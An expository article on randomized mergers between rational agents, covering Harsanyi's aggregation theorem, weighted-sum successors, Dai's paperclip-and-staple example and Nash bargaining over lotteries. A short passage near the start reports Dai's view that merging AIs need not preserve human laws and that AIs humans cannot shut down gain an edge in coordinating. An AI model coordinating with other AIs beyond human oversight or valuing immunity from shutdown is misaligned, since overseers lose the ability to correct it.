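# Randomized mergers between agents and the fairness of drawing a goal by lot

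## Why would merged agents be expected to maximize a weighted sum of their goals?

In the theory of cooperation between rational agents, a merger is an arrangement in which several agents hand over their resources to one successor whose goals they have agreed on. Agents with conflicting goals can often do better this way than by fighting, and sometimes better than by trading. The usual proposal is a weighted-sum merger, in which the successor maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the original agents' goals, each expressed as a numerical scale. In a randomized merger, a lottery instead decides which goals, or which set of weights, the successor receives. The subject draws on welfare economics, where economists have argued since the 1950s about how a society should combine its members' preferences over uncertain prospects, and on more recent discussion of how advanced AI systems might cooperate.

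The AI version of the idea goes back to *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008), a mailing-list post by the computer engineer Wei Dai. The post starts from two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running a firm pursue their own ends. Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought merging would suit them much better. They could build a third AI that tries to optimize a weighted average of their two utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI has the agreed goal. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent.

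Dai described two consequences of such mergers in a later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that can merge have no need of human-style laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people cannot count on them to preserve those laws for human use. And an AI that humans can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one that they can't, which would put it at a disadvantage. A 2023 reply, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, points out that AIs may well have no explicit utility functions, in which case talk of merging them makes little more sense than talk of merging humans' utility functions. This is a fair worry about how anyone would build the successor, but a weaker objection to the argument about what the successor's goal should be. In the sense relevant to that argument, a utility function is a way of describing an agent's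 preferences, and it exists whenever those preferences satisfy a few conditions, whether or not it is a component inside the agent.

### Utility functions and the independence axiom

The conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published them in the 1940s. They concern preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single probability of 1. There are four axioms:

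- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, finds P at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same odds, leaves their ranking unchanged.

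The independence axiom does most of the work in what follows. Write P ≻ Q for "the agent prefers P to Q", and (1 − t)P + tR for the lottery that yields P with probability 1 − t and R with probability t. In the form that Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, uses, the axiom is:

if P ≻ Q, then (1 − t)P + tR ≻ (1 − t)Q + tR, for every lottery R and every t from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

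Suppose an agent prefers a ton of copper to a ton of tin and is offered a choice between two coin tosses. Both give a ton of gold on tails, but on heads one gives the copper and the other gives the tin. The agent should prefer the toss with the copper, because the tosses differ only on heads and it prefers copper to tin. This holds whatever prize the two tosses share on tails.

If the agent is indifferent between copper and tin, the axioms require it to value a toss between them the same as either metal for certain, so it can't prefer the toss. This requirement is hard to object to when the prizes are metals, but it is more controversial when the prizes go to different people.

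Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it had a utility function, a number u(x) for each outcome x, and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility:

U(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₖu(xₖ),

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities that P attaches to the outcomes x₁ to xₖ. Such an agent is an expected-utility agent.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how to construct utilities, using fruit as an example. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and set the utility of a banana at 1 and of a coconut at 0. The utility of a strawberry is then the probability s at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that pays a banana with probability s and a coconut otherwise. Suppose s is 0.6, and the same procedure gives 0.4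 for an apple. A 50–50 chance of a strawberry or an apple is then equivalent to a gamble that pays a banana with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5 and a coconut otherwise. The utility of the mixture is therefore 0.5, the average of the two fruits' utilities.

The endpoints were arbitrary, however. The scale still describes the same preferences if we multiply it by a positive number or add a constant, so there is no natural way to convert one agent's units of utility into another's.

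### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi asked what happens if a group's preferences obey the same axioms as its members'. The result is the main formal reason for expecting a merged agent to maximize a weighted sum. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out its core version, which has three premises:

1. Each of n individuals has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Let U₁, …, Uₙ be utility functions for them.
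2. The group's preferences over the same lotteries also satisfy the axioms. Let W be a utility function for the group.
3. Whenever every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too. This condition is Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant b doesn't affect any choice, but the weights a₁ to aₙ do, and the assumptions so far allow them to be negative. A group with W = U₁ − U₂, which likes whatever its second member dislikes, still satisfies Pareto indifference, because it is indifferent between two lotteries whenever both members are. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) make the same observation in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* for a more general setting in which agents sometimes cannot compare two lotteries.

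Ruling out such spite requires a condition about preference as well as indifference. If the group must find P at least as good as Q whenever every individual does, then the weights can all be chosen to be zero or positive, as Danan et al. state the result in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. Mongin and Pivato use a stronger condition, strict Pareto: if nobody prefers Q to P and at least one individual prefers P, then the group prefers P. With this added, the weights can all be chosen to be positive. The weights are not always unique, however. If two agents have the same utility function U, then 2U can be written as U + U or as 3U − U. Hosoya notes for this reason that positive weights are available in such cases but not forced.

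The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that has to serve many people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want after reflection. The post replaces Pareto indifference with two conditions that may be easier to accept. The AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and there is at least one pair of options, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. Pareto indifference then follows. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. If a tiny chance of C is mixed into A, and an equal chance of D into B, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI must as well. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the AI cannot prefer B to A. Swapping C and D in the mixtures shows that it cannot prefer A to B either.

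This is a strong argument for agents designing a successor. If the successor is an expected-utility agent but its utility function is not a weighted sum of theirs, there will be some choice where it does not follow a preference they all share. A commenter on the post objected that the mere possibility of a bad result is not decisive, and that one should ask how likely it is and how bad it would be. The reply was that anyone would be tempted to patch such an AI with a special rule, "if X is best for everyone, do X", and that the patched AI would no longer satisfy the axioms. That seems right, but it leaves open why the successor should satisfy the axioms in the first place.

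### The proof for two agents

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. This shortened version keeps their two characters, Ann and Bob, whose utilities each run from 0 (their worst outcome) to 1 (their best). An outcome (x, y) gives Ann utility x and Bob utility y, and W(x, y) is the group's utility, scaled so that W(0, 0) = 0 and W(1, 1) = 1.

Compare two coin tosses. The first yields (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, so Ann and Bob do well together or badly together. The second yields (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails, so that exactly one of them does well. Ann's expected utility is x/2 in both cases and Bob's is y/2 in both. Each of them is indifferent, and by Pareto indifference the group is too. The group is an expected-utility agent, so its two expected utilities must be equal:

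½W(x, y) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y).

Since W(0, 0) = 0, this gives W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y). Ann's part and Bob's part have come apart.

It remains to show that each part is proportional to the person's utility. By the way the scale was built, Ann is indifferent between utility x for certain and a gamble with probability x of her best outcome and otherwise her worst. Keep Bob at his worst throughout and he is indifferent as well. So the group is indifferent, and W(x, 0) = x × W(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives W(0, y) = y × W(0, 1). Call the two fixed numbers w and v, and

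W(x, y) = wx + vy.

The argument needed both premises about the group. Pareto indifference made the group treat the two tosses alike, and the expected-utility assumption turned that equal treatment into an equation about sums.

The proof uses outcomes such as (1, 1), in which both parties get their best result, and it assumes that Ann's and Bob's results can be recombined freely. Harsanyi's own proof relied on an assumption of this kind, which he did not make explicit until 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think the assumption is harmless in ethics, where one may consider any logically possible situation. But it can fail for mergers, because two AIs that each want the whole universe for themselves cannot reach (1, 1). The theorem still holds without the assumption. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) credit Domotor and Border with showing this around 1980.

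The general proof can be pictured by plotting each lottery as a point whose coordinates are the two agents' expected utilities. Both agents are indifferent between lotteries at the same point, so the group must be too, and its utility depends only on the point. Mixing two lotteries gives a point on the straight line between them, and the group's utility changes in proportion along that line. A function that behaves this way along every line is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. With this greater generality, the weights may no longer be unique.

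### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine the weights. In the proof, w is the group's utility for Ann having her best outcome and Bob his worst, and the premises do not fix its value. Harsanyi recognized in 1955 that different observers would arrive at different weights, and Mongin and Pivato regret that he later moved away from this insight. Specifying equal weights is not enough. If one agent multiplies its utility function by ten, its preferences stay the same, but a successor that adds up the two functions will now favor that agent heavily. One remedy is to rescale every function to run from 0 to 1 before adding, but the theorem does not supply that choice either, and agents negotiating a merger would have to bargain over it.

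The long dispute over whether Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximize total well-being, matters less for mergers. The economist Amartya Sen argued that it does not, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities record choices among lotteries and need not measure how well off anybody is. His point is logically sound, but an agent deciding whether to merge wants to know how well the successor will do by the agent's own preferences over lotteries, and the agent's own expected utility measures that.

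A more serious limit is that Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone shares. Mongin and Pivato describe what happens when agents have their own probabilities, as in Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty. If two agents have different utility functions, rank at least one pair of prospects the same way, and form a group that satisfies both Savage's axioms and the Pareto principle, then their probabilities must be identical. This is because the weighted sum multiplies Ann's utility in each state of the world by a₁ times her probability for that state, and Bob's by a₂ times his. If their probabilities differ, the relative weight of their utilities changes from state to state, so no single group utility function fits every state.

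Dai ran into a version of this problem within two months of the original proposal, in which the successor averaged its parents' beliefs as well as their goals. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) gives the example of an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility if spent elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3 units to each of two AIs. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. Acting alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, so it tries. A successor with averaged beliefs gives each guess a probability of 0.45, expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, and leaves the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

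One reply in the discussion of the forum post on Harsanyi was that a sufficiently capable AI would have better estimates than anyone it served, so the Pareto condition could refer to what people would want if they shared those estimates. Dai was unsure and thought it depended on what prior beliefs really are. The difficulty doesn't arise with a coin or other random device that both parties trust, because they then agree on the odds.

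The remaining premise is that the group itself is an expected-utility agent. Harsanyi thought the group should be as rational as its members. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that when two people equally deserve a prize, a group might reasonably prefer tossing a coin for it to handing it to one of them. The independence axiom forbids this preference.

### Prospects, results and the option of walking away

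Diamond's objection depends on whether one judges a lottery ex ante, by the prospects it offers before the draw, or ex post, by its results. If a fair coin decides which of two agents gets everything, then ex ante each has an expected utility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ex post one has 1 and the other has 0. Harsanyi's Pareto condition is ex ante, since it applies to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes.

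A second argument for weighted sums does not require the group to have preferences. It relies on the Pareto frontier, the set of results at which no agent can gain without another losing. Here a result is a pair of expected utilities, one for each agent. Because the agents can always randomize between two plans, the achievable pairs form a convex region, meaning one without dents. Every point on its Pareto frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the two utilities, with no negative weights, though other points may tie with it. So agents who take every gain that leaves neither of them worse off will end up at a point that maximizes such a sum.

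Whether agents will agree to such a merger depends on their fallbacks, meaning what each expects to get if no merger takes place. Harsanyi's theorem does not take fallbacks into account. In the same forum discussion, Dai suggested adding a requirement that an AI leave nobody with lower expected utility than they would have had without it. A commenter found this plainly unreasonable as ethics, because a kidnapper would be worse off if the victim went free. Dai replied that the matter looked more like bargaining than altruism, and that anyone with the power to stop the project needs a reason not to. Whatever its merits as a moral principle, Dai's reading is the natural one for mergers, because an agent that expects less from the merger than from its fallback can decline and keep its resources.

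Suppose two agents each own half of a computing cluster and have different research projects. A successor could run the whole cluster for the first agent, run it all for the second, or split it. If it split the cluster, each project would lose only 30% of the value it would have with the whole cluster, because the last machines added to a project contribute the least. Without a merger, the agents would compete for power and cooling, and each would expect a utility of 0.4. Let the first agent's utility have weight w and the second's 1 − w.

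| Plan | First agent | Second agent | Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | Weighted sum, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for the first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All for the second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Split | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With equal weights, the successor splits the cluster, and each agent gets 0.7 instead of the 0.4 it would otherwise have expected. The same is true for any w between 0.3 and 0.7, so the agents don't need to settle the weights very precisely. At w = 0.8, the successor runs everything for the first agent, so the second expects nothing from the merger and turns it down.

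## How can a fixed weighted sum leave one side with nothing?

The agents with the computing cluster could avoid a one-sided result by choosing a less extreme weight. But if agents have no worthwhile way to split their resources, there may be no weight they would both accept. Dai pointed this out in September 2008, in the same post as the alien safe example.

### Paperclips and staples

One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility (a "util") if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. Two shares of 60% don't fit into one universe, so at most one of the AIs can succeed. An even split gives both of them 0, and both may also lose if they fight a war that devastates them. The game is therefore not zero-sum, since one side's loss is not always the other's gain.

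Dai's post gives no success rates, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a successor that put everything into paperclips would succeed with probability 0.90, and one that put everything into staples would succeed with probability 0.88. A failed attempt leaves nothing for the other goal. Without a merger, the AIs go to war, and the paperclip AI reaches its goal with probability 0.40, the staple AI reaches its goal with probability 0.30, and neither does with probability 0.30. Since each utility is either 1 or 0, an AI's expected utility is its probability of success.

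| Plan | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Successor pursues paperclips | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Successor pursues staples | 0 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Fair coin decides | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.445 |

With equal weights, the successor pursues paperclips, because 0.45 is more than 0.44. It puts no effort into staples, although the two goals are almost equally promising. This is a corner solution, a best choice that lies at an extreme of the options. The staple AI can work this out beforehand. Merging would cut its chance of success from 0.30 to 0, so it refuses, and the two AIs fight instead.

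A fair coin toss would have spared the two AIs the war. If heads commits all the resources to paperclips and tails commits them all to staples, the paperclip AI succeeds with probability ½ × 0.90 = 0.45 and the staple AI with probability ½ × 0.88 = 0.44. Both do better than in the war, so both accept. But a successor with equal weights would not toss the coin if the choice were left to it, because the coin's weighted sum is the average of the sums for paperclips and staples, which can't be higher than the larger of the two.

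Changing the weights doesn't help. Let w be the weight on the paperclip AI's utility and 1 − w the weight on the staple AI's. Pursuing paperclips scores 0.90w and pursuing staples scores 0.88(1 − w). The two are equal when

w = 0.88 / (0.90 + 0.88) ≈ 0.494.

Above this weight the successor makes only paperclips, and below it only staples. At w = 0.49, for example, paperclips score 0.441 and staples about 0.449, so the paperclip AI now expects nothing and refuses. Changing the weight by one hundredth has moved everything from one AI to the other, and no weight makes the successor divide the prospects between them.

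At the switching point, the successor is indifferent between paperclips, staples and every lottery over the two. It might toss a fair coin, but it has no reason to do that instead of choosing staples outright. If it learned that staples had a success rate of 0.881 rather than 0.88, it would stop being indifferent and make staples.

At this one weight, the coin does maximize a weighted sum, since nothing scores higher. In a comment on abramdemski's *Complete Class* (2018), a forum post about the foundations of decision theory, the user jessicata distinguishes weights that rationalize a result a group has already reached from weights that could generate it. Here, someone who watched the AIs toss a fair coin could say afterwards that they were maximizing a sum with a paperclip weight of 0.494. But no one could have derived the fair coin from that weight, because a lottery with a 90% chance of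 paperclips would score just as well.

The AIs don't avoid the problem by staying separate, either. Dai's original proposal suggested that minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could each adopt the same combined utility function. With equal weights, the staple AI would then have to modify itself into a second paperclip maker.

The argument assumes that both AIs know before they merge which goal is more likely to succeed. The staple AI might accept equal weights if it thought staples could well be the easier goal.

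### Would they have to build an irrational successor?

Dai drew a broad conclusion from the example. Two agents that are rational by the standards of decision theory may refuse to merge into a successor that is also rational by those standards, yet agree to merge into one that isn't. The successor they want is one that prefers the coin to certain paperclips and also to certain staples. No expected-utility agent has such a preference. Suppose the successor prefers paperclips to staples. By the independence axiom, it can mix each of them with an equal chance of paperclips and the ranking will stay the same:

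½ paperclips + ½ paperclips ≻ ½ staples + ½ paperclips.

The left side is paperclips for certain and the right side is the coin, so the successor prefers paperclips to the coin. By the same reasoning, if it prefers staples to paperclips, it prefers staples to the coin. If it is indifferent between the two goals, it is also indifferent between either goal and the coin.

Dai had found a similar result in the example of the safe, where the agents' beliefs differ instead of their goals. From these two examples, Dai suggested that nobody should expect AIs to be bound by standard decision theory, and that the theory needs a broader notion of rationality. Standard decision theory was developed to guide individuals, but an AI may have to represent a group's interests, either because it was formed by a merger or because its designers meant it to serve many people.

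The paperclip example supports only the claim that the two AIs, taken as a pair, want something that no single expected-utility agent could want. The AI they build need not be irrational, because they can toss the coin before building it. If it lands heads, they build an AI that cares only about paperclips, and if it lands tails, one that cares only about staples. Either AI satisfies all the axioms. When another forum user proposed a similar procedure some years later, Dai agreed that it technically works but found it unsatisfying. The original AIs have to pick the odds themselves, and the resulting AI doesn't share the preference that led them to toss a coin.

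### What each side needs from a merger

To agree to a merger, an agent needs an expected utility above its fallback. In the example, the paperclip AI needs a chance of success above 0.40, and the staple AI needs one above 0.30. Both thresholds are lower than the "close to 50%" chance that, according to Dai's post, the AI with the less promising goal should require before agreeing. A fair coin does give each AI close to 50%.

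A lottery that chooses paperclips with probability 0.64 and staples with probability 0.36 gives the paperclip AI a 0.64 × 0.90 = 0.576 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.36 × 0.88 ≈ 0.317 chance. The staple AI still does better than it would in the war. It may well hold out for better odds, since the other side is getting most of the gain, but if this is the final offer, it does better to accept.

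A 50% chance may be too little for a stronger agent. If the paperclip AI could win the war with probability 0.60, it would turn down the fair coin, which gives it only 0.45.

Dai's figure is about right for two equally strong AIs whose war would destroy almost nothing, since each would expect to win about half the time. But these AIs would have little reason to merge. The more destructive the war, the less each side can expect from fighting, and the more mergers both would accept. Dai later gave the correct condition, that nobody should end up with lower expected utility than without the AI, alongside a version of this example in which each AI needs 90% of the universe and has a 30% chance of getting it by fighting.

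The political scientist Fearon (1995) made a similar point about states in *Rationalist explanations for war*. If a fight is costly and its result uncertain, then under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both states, if rational, would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach it. The paperclip and staple AIs may fail because they have limited themselves to successors with fixed weights. Except at the switching point, every such successor is certain to ignore one of the two goals. Even an AI with a 1% chance of winning the war should refuse to hand its resources to a successor that will never pursue its goal.

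### Dividing a cake

The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a simpler example in 2025. Alice and Bob are expected-utility agents whose utilities are linear in cake, so that the tenth slice is worth as much to them as the first. They are thinking of merging into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice gets a share a of the cake and has weight w, while Bob gets the rest and has weight 1 − w, the sum is

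wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)a.

If w is more than ½, the sum is highest when Alice gets all the cake. If w is less than ½, it is highest when Bob does. If w is exactly ½, the sum is ½ however the cake is divided. The merged agent could then split the cake evenly, but Ngo objects that the smallest incentive would change its mind. Suppose a friend of Alice's offers the agent slightly cheaper flour on condition that Alice eats everything. Cheaper flour means a little more cake in total, so the agent takes the offer and Bob gets nothing.

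The forum post *Total utilitarianism is fine* discusses the same difficulty, using a good worth 1 util per kilogram to Alice and 2 to Bob, and dismisses it as an artifact of the linear utilities. Real people get less out of each extra kilogram, the post argues, and with diminishing utilities a weighted sum will divide the good. This is correct as far as it goes. If each person's utility is the square root of their share of a cake, the best division gives Alice

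a = w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

At w = 0.5 she gets half, and at w = 0.6 she gets about 69%. Her share grows smoothly with her weight, and Bob gets something unless his weight is zero. But this helps only agents with diminishing marginal utility. That is a reasonable assumption about people and food, but a less safe one about AIs, which might have almost any kind of goal.

In both examples, maximizing the weighted sum gives everything to one side, except that at one weight all the options along a flat stretch of the Pareto frontier tie. Alice and Bob don't need a lottery, because they can agree on half a cake each and build a successor that is bound to that division instead of one that is free to reallocate the cake to raise the sum. Since their utilities are linear, half a cake for certain is worth as much to each of them as a fair coin toss for the whole cake. The paperclip and staple AIs have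 no such alternative, because half a universe is worth nothing to either.

Two agents with equal claims to a resource can split it or toss a coin for it, and which is better depends on the shape of their utilities. This comparison assumes that each agent values the whole resource at 1 and that the winner of the toss is certain to get all of it.

| Utility of a share | Each agent's utility from an even split | Each agent's expected utility from a fair coin |
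|---|---|---|
| Square root of the share | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Equal to the share | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Square of the share | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 from 60% upward, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The coin toss is worth 0.5 in every row, while the value of the split falls from one row to the next. When utility is the square of the share, an agent values half the resource for certain the same as a one-in-four chance of all of it, so both agents prefer a coin toss for the whole resource. The 60% goals are an extreme case of the same effect.

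Students of war call this the problem of indivisible goods. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) list such goods among three reasons rational states might fight, along with uncertainty about the costs of war and shifts in power. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two countries that both claim a holy site. Neither would be content with half, but both might prefer drawing lots to fighting, provided the loser honors the result.

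## When is a lottery needed, between what, and at what odds?

Two agents can divide a cake without a lottery, but the paperclip and staple AIs need one. A graph helps show which other cases do. Each plan for the successor is a point, with the first agent's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second agent's on the vertical axis. A lottery between two plans lies on the straight line between their points, and the odds determine where. Since the agents can randomize, the attainable points form a convex region, and its upper right edge is the Pareto frontier.

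### Curves, kinks and flat stretches

The forum post *A fungibility theorem* (2013) states, for any set of policies that can be mixed at random, that every point on this frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities. A companion post, *Proof of fungibility theorem*, proves it. With two agents, the proof comes down to drawing a line. Pick a point P on the frontier and shade everything above it and to its right. No attainable point lies in the shaded area, because there one agent could gain without the other losing. The shaded area and the attainable region are both convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap. This line passes through P. It can't slope upward, or it would cut through the shaded area. So there is a weight w between 0 and 1 for which

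w × (first agent's utility) + (1 − w) × (second agent's utility)

is the same all along the line, and no attainable point scores higher than P.

But other points may score just as high, depending on the shape of the frontier around P. Take again two agents whose utility is the square root of their share of a cake. If the first gets a share a, their utilities are √a and √(1 − a). The squares of these add up to 1, so the frontier is a quarter of a circle. A line that doesn't enter a circle can touch it at only one point, so each weight has exactly one best division. If the agents agree that the first should get 64% of the cake, their utilities are 0.8 and 0.6, and a successor with the matching weight of 4/7, or about 0.571, will choose only that division. A lottery has no use here, because its expected utilities lie on a straight line between two points of the circle, and that line runs inside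 the circle, where both agents could do better.

At a kink in the frontier, lines with many different slopes touch the same point. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) gives an example in which Bill owns five items, Jack owns four, and neither has money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything but a box, and Jack gives Bill everything but a hat. On the scales Nash uses, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. A successor that maximized a weighted sum of their utilities would make the same exchange for any weight on Bill's utility between 1/4 and 1/3, so they could agree on a rough weight and still get Nash's solution.

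On a flat stretch of the frontier, every point has the same weighted sum of utilities, so the weights don't determine which point the agents agreed on. The agents need a lottery if no plan without randomness, such as giving each of them half a cake, reaches that point.

Commenters on the 2013 post questioned whether deriving weights is useful. To find the weights, the agents first have to work out the frontier and choose a point on it by some other method, such as bargaining. An AI built to maximize the matching weighted sum would only repeat a calculation they had already done, so they might as well build one that carries out the bargain. The weights would also differ from one set of options to another, so no single weighted sum reproduces a bargaining procedure across all of them.

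One answer is that a successor can use weights to decide what to do in situations its makers didn't foresee. That is an advantage on a curve or at a kink, although the makers might have bargained to a different result in the new situation. On a flat stretch the objection is stronger, because the AI may pick any point on the stretch and so can't even repeat the calculation. According to a parenthetical remark in a comment under *A fungibility theorem*, one might have to work backwards to a coin flip over sets of weights instead of a single set.

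### Drawing the weights

A later forum proposal makes this coin flip part of the bargain. The agents bargain over a probability distribution over weights, draw one set of weights from it, and build a successor that maximizes the corresponding weighted sum. The paperclip and staple AIs, for example, could agree on a 50% chance that paperclips get a weight of 0.6 and a 50% chance that they get 0.4. The successor would make paperclips in the first case and staples in the second, so this is equivalent to flipping a fair coin.

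Any winning weight above 0.494 leads to paperclips, but the exact weight matters if the successor later discovers that its paperclip project is bound to fail. With a weight of 0.6 it will switch to staples, but with a weight of 1 it has no reason to, because staples are worth nothing to it. The loser of the draw should therefore ask to keep some weight, and the winner gives up little by agreeing.

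In a comment on abramdemski's post, the user cousin_it described a version with three steps, which is meant to reach any point on the frontier when the AIs' utility functions are bounded:

1. Use weighted sums. These reach every "pointy" point, meaning one that some set of weights picks out on its own.
2. Add rules for breaking ties, such as "maximize U + V, and if options tie, maximize U". These reach some of the points at the ends of flat stretches.
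3. Let a random draw decide which of these goals the merged AI receives. This reaches the remaining points on flat stretches.

The user jessicata didn't see why the second step was necessary. If the frontier is made of flat faces, like the surface of a cut gem, any point on a face is a mixture of that face's corners, and weighted sums already reach the corners. cousin_it replied that the frontier might pass smoothly from flat to curved, with no corner where the flat part ends. jessicata accepted this.

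Suppose two agents are dividing a cake. Each values every slice equally while its share is between 30% and 70%, but an extra slice is worth gradually more as its share falls below 30% and gradually less as its share rises above 70%. With equal weights, all divisions from 30:70 to 70:30 tie. If the first agent's weight is even slightly higher, its share goes past 70%. So no weights single out the 70:30 division, and it isn't a mixture of other points on the frontier. It can still be selected by maximizing the unweighted sum of the agents' utilities and breaking ties in favor of the first agent.

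In practice the agents can probably skip this step. A weight just above one half gives the first agent a share just above 70%, and cousin_it granted that the issue disappears "if things are finite enough". An AI that follows the tie-breaking rule also violates the continuity axiom. Suppose it prefers A to B only on the tie-break, and B to C because C has a lower sum. Then no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, because any chance of C lowers the sum and makes the mixture worse than B, while A for certain is better. The successor would no longer be an expected-utility agent, and the agents would gain only a point that they can approach as closely as they like with ordinary weights.

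With two agents, the draw never needs more than two possible successors, because any point on a flat stretch of the frontier lies between its two ends. With three agents, a flat part of the frontier can be a triangle, and reaching a point inside it may take three possible successors.

### The odds for paperclips and staples

Let q be the probability that the draw selects paperclips. The paperclip AI then succeeds with probability 0.90q and the staple AI with probability 0.88(1 − q). Their fallbacks are 0.40 and 0.30, so the paperclip AI accepts if

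0.90q > 0.40, that is, q > 0.444,

and the staple AI accepts if

0.88(1 − q) > 0.30, that is, q < 0.659.

Both agents prefer any q between about 0.44 and 0.66 to war. Every q from 0 to 1 gives a point on the frontier, so requiring the outcome to be on the frontier doesn't narrow this range.

Nash proposed a way to choose. The theory assumes two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences, and it measures each one's utility as a gain over the fallback. Nash required the solution to meet three conditions:

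- No attainable point is better for both bargainers.
- If some options are removed but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.
- If the two bargainers' situations are symmetric, they gain equally.

The solution must also stay the same if one bargainer's utility function is multiplied by a positive number. The only rule that satisfies all these conditions is to choose the point where the product of the two gains is largest.

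The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No attainable point has gains that add up to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) toward such a point would raise the product above 1. The attainable region therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the bargainers and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2. If the whole square were attainable, symmetry and the first condition would make (1, 1) the solution. Since (1, 1) is also in the smaller, actual region, the second condition makes it the solution there too.

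Nash had lotteries in mind from the start, and noted that two bargainers might fairly let a "probability method" settle which of them benefits. For paperclips and staples, the product of the gains is

(0.90q − 0.40) × (0.88(1 − q) − 0.30) = 0.792 × (q − 0.444) × (0.659 − q).

This is largest halfway between 0.444 and 0.659, at q ≈ 0.55.

| Chance of paperclips | Paperclip AI's gain over war | Staple AI's gain over war | Product |
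|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.184 | 0.0009 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.0070 |
| 0.55 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.0091 |
| 0.60 | 0.140 | 0.052 | 0.0073 |
| 0.64 | 0.176 | 0.017 | 0.0030 |

A simpler calculation gives the same number. The paperclip AI needs at least a 0.444 chance of winning the draw, and the staple AI needs at least 0.341. These minimums add up to 0.785, and splitting the remaining 0.215 equally gives odds of about 0.55 to 0.45. The other well-known bargaining solution, by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from an acceptable deal. On a single flat stretch such as this one, it gives the same odds.

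The result depends heavily on the fallbacks. If the paperclip AI had a 0.60 chance of winning the war and the staple AI a 0.10 chance, their minimum odds would be 0.667 and 0.114, and splitting the remainder equally would put the chance of paperclips at about 0.78. If their chances in the war were 0.60 and 0.30, the minimums would add up to slightly more than 1, and no lottery would satisfy both. Merging would gain them nothing over fighting, because the war would leave both goals unmet only 10% of the time and the merged AI would fail at least that often.

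Unlike a weighted sum, Nash's rule gives the same answer whatever units the agents use. If the staple AI multiplies its utility function by ten, every product in the table is ten times as large, and the best q is still 0.55. The bargain also yields a set of weights, each inversely proportional to that agent's gain. The unrounded gains are 0.0966 for the paperclip AI and 0.0944 for the staple AI, which makes the paperclip weight

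0.0944 / (0.0966 + 0.0944) ≈ 0.494.

This is the weight at which a successor is indifferent between the two goals.

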